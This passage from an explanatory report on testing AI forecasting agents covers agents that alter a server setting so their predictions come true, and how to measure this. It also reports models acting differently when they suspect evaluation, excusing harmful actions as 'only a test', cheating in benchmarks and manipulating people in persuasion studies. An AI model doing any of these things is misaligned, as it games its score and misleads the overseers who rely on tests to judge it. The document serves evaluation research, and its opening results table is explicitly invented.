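| Condition | Acted towards the outcome | Comparison rate | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast requested, accuracy not rewarded | 60 (15%) | 6% | 9 (4.8 to 13.2) |
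| Forecast requested, accuracy rewarded | 84 (21%) | 6% | 15 (10.4 to 19.6) |
| Random forecast placed in context | 48 (12%) | 5% | 7 (3.2 to 10.8) |
| Placebo note naming a server | 26 (6.5%) | 5% | 1.5 (−1.7 to 4.7) |

These results would mean that asking the agent for a forecast makes it more likely to bring about what it predicted. Rewarding accuracy adds 6 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 11.3. The third row is the most important because the agent didn't choose the forecast. Its effect exceeds the placebo's by 5.5 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 9.5, so naming a server doesn't explain the whole effect.

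These intervals assume every run is independent, which is unlikely if many runs share a scenario. Suppose each condition has 20 runs in each of 20 scenarios, for a total of 400, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the interval around the 9-point difference widens to between 1.8 and 16.2 points. Using the same scenarios in every condition and comparing conditions within each scenario can recover some of this precision. Murphy compared forecasting systems this way because differences in question difficulty accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in performance.

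Even if the agent never touches the setting in 400 runs, its true rate of interference could still be about 0.75 per cent (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). A company that runs such an agent 100,000 times a week could see hundreds of cases of interference in that time.

The tester can also look for the pattern that Dai and colleagues found near even prices. Setting East improves the agent's expected Brier score by about 0.19 when the batch already has a 60 per cent chance of running on East, but by only about 0.04 when the chance is 90 per cent. An agent that interferes to improve its score should do so more often at 60 per cent, while one that only copies the note has no reason to.

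### Innocent reasons for acting

A helpful agent can appear to be interfering when it is only being thorough. Suppose a tester uses the software build, and the agent inspects the code more carefully because it was asked for a forecast. It might find more faults, repair them and correctly predict a pass. If its rate of repairs rose from 50 to 60 per cent, the measure would show 10 points of interference.

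Random forecasts deal with this problem well. If the agent makes the repair half the time whether its note predicts a pass or a failure, the note has had no effect. The identical servers reduce the problem further because there is nothing to repair, though an agent might still prefer one server because its error log seems tidier. Asking which server ran yesterday's batch would be a good additional control, since it draws attention to the servers without asking for a forecast.

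The wording of the request can cause false positives too. "Make sure you get this right" could mean "think carefully" or "make your answer come true". A tester should try several wordings, including one in which the user says plainly that they want an estimate and don't want the schedule changed. If adding this statement stops the interference, the agent may have misunderstood the original request, or it may have been willing to interfere whenever nobody had forbidden it. The second would still be a fault in an agent that receives many requests without such a warning. Mentions of the score or the user's wishes in the agent's written reasoning may help distinguish these cases.

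Some models explain harmful actions by saying that their environment isn't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines the incident in AISI's cybersecurity test, found that models said their targets were simulated even when the evidence they had didn't justify it. The report advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. So a forecasting agent that writes "this is only a test, so I'll set it to East" should still count as having interfered.

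### When the agent recognises the test

An agent might also behave better than usual because it suspects it is being tested. UK AISI's pre-release testing suggests this suspicion is now common. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of runs in one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

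Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites AISI's comparison of two earlier Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Yet Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted in 11.0 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3 per cent. A tester who looked only for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

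Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and another which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in one direction when the description was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

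A newer model may be more sensitive to being told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 per cent, but the previous version's only from 57 to 53 per cent. This was a quick experiment in one environment, and the author calls the results very tentative. Still, it shows why developers can't assume that findings about older models apply to the latest one.

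Anthropic has looked for the same influence inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's automated audits and 36 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's, readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a substantive choice. As cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, which someone would need to know to correct the test results.

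In the server test, the agent would have to work out that the tester cares about the setting rather than the error logs or the accuracy of the forecast. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that guessing the purpose of a test matters more than recognising that it is a test. The tester can measure the effect of knowing the purpose by telling the agent what it is in a random half of the runs. Suppose the difference caused by requesting a forecast falls from 9 points to 1 when the agent knows the purpose. This would show that the agent can hold back when it understands what the test measures, so a low result from a model that often guesses the purpose would be weak evidence of good behaviour.

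Making the test resemble ordinary work also helps. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model said it was being tested during evaluations with how often it said so during real use. A much higher rate in the evaluations would suggest that they look artificial. A similar rate is only mildly reassuring because, as the report notes, a model may recognise a test without saying so.

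### Ability and inclination

An agent may leave the setting alone because it isn't inclined to interfere, or because it hasn't worked out how the setting affects the batch. Only the first reason would still be reassuring after an upgrade, since a more capable agent might work out the effect.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured a model's tendency to manipulate people separately from its success in influencing them. The researchers recruited 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India to consider public policy, investments or health supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of changing their minds, while others read information cards that favoured one side. The researchers then measured whether participants changed their views and whether they would act on them, for example by signing a petition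 or giving up part of their payment.

In the policy conversations, the researchers also counted responses that contained manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. When they told the model to use such techniques, 30.3 per cent of its responses contained at least one. When they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive, 8.8 per cent did. Both versions influenced participants more than the cards did on most measures, but the researchers found no significant difference in influence between the two versions.

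The researchers had given the model the goal, so the 8.8 per cent doesn't measure spontaneous manipulation. It is closer to a measure of what an agent might do if its training had already given it a stake in the outcome. The results are most relevant to forecasting agents that talk to people, because they could influence an event by persuading someone to act.

To separate ability from inclination, the tester can add runs to the server test in which the user tells the agent to make the batch run on East. If the agent changes the setting in 98 of 100 such runs but leaves it alone after making a forecast, it is able to change the setting but apparently not inclined to. If it succeeds in only 10 of 100, the tester has learned little about what a more capable version would do.

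The distinction also affects what the tester should count. In the invented results, asking for a forecast makes the agent choose East in an extra 9 per cent of runs. Each of those choices raises the chance that the batch runs on East from 60 to 95 per cent, so the overall rate of running on East rises by only about 3 percentage points. A tester who looked only at where the batch ran would need more than 1,800 runs in each condition to detect that difference with the same confidence, whereas 400 were enough to detect the change in the agent's choices.
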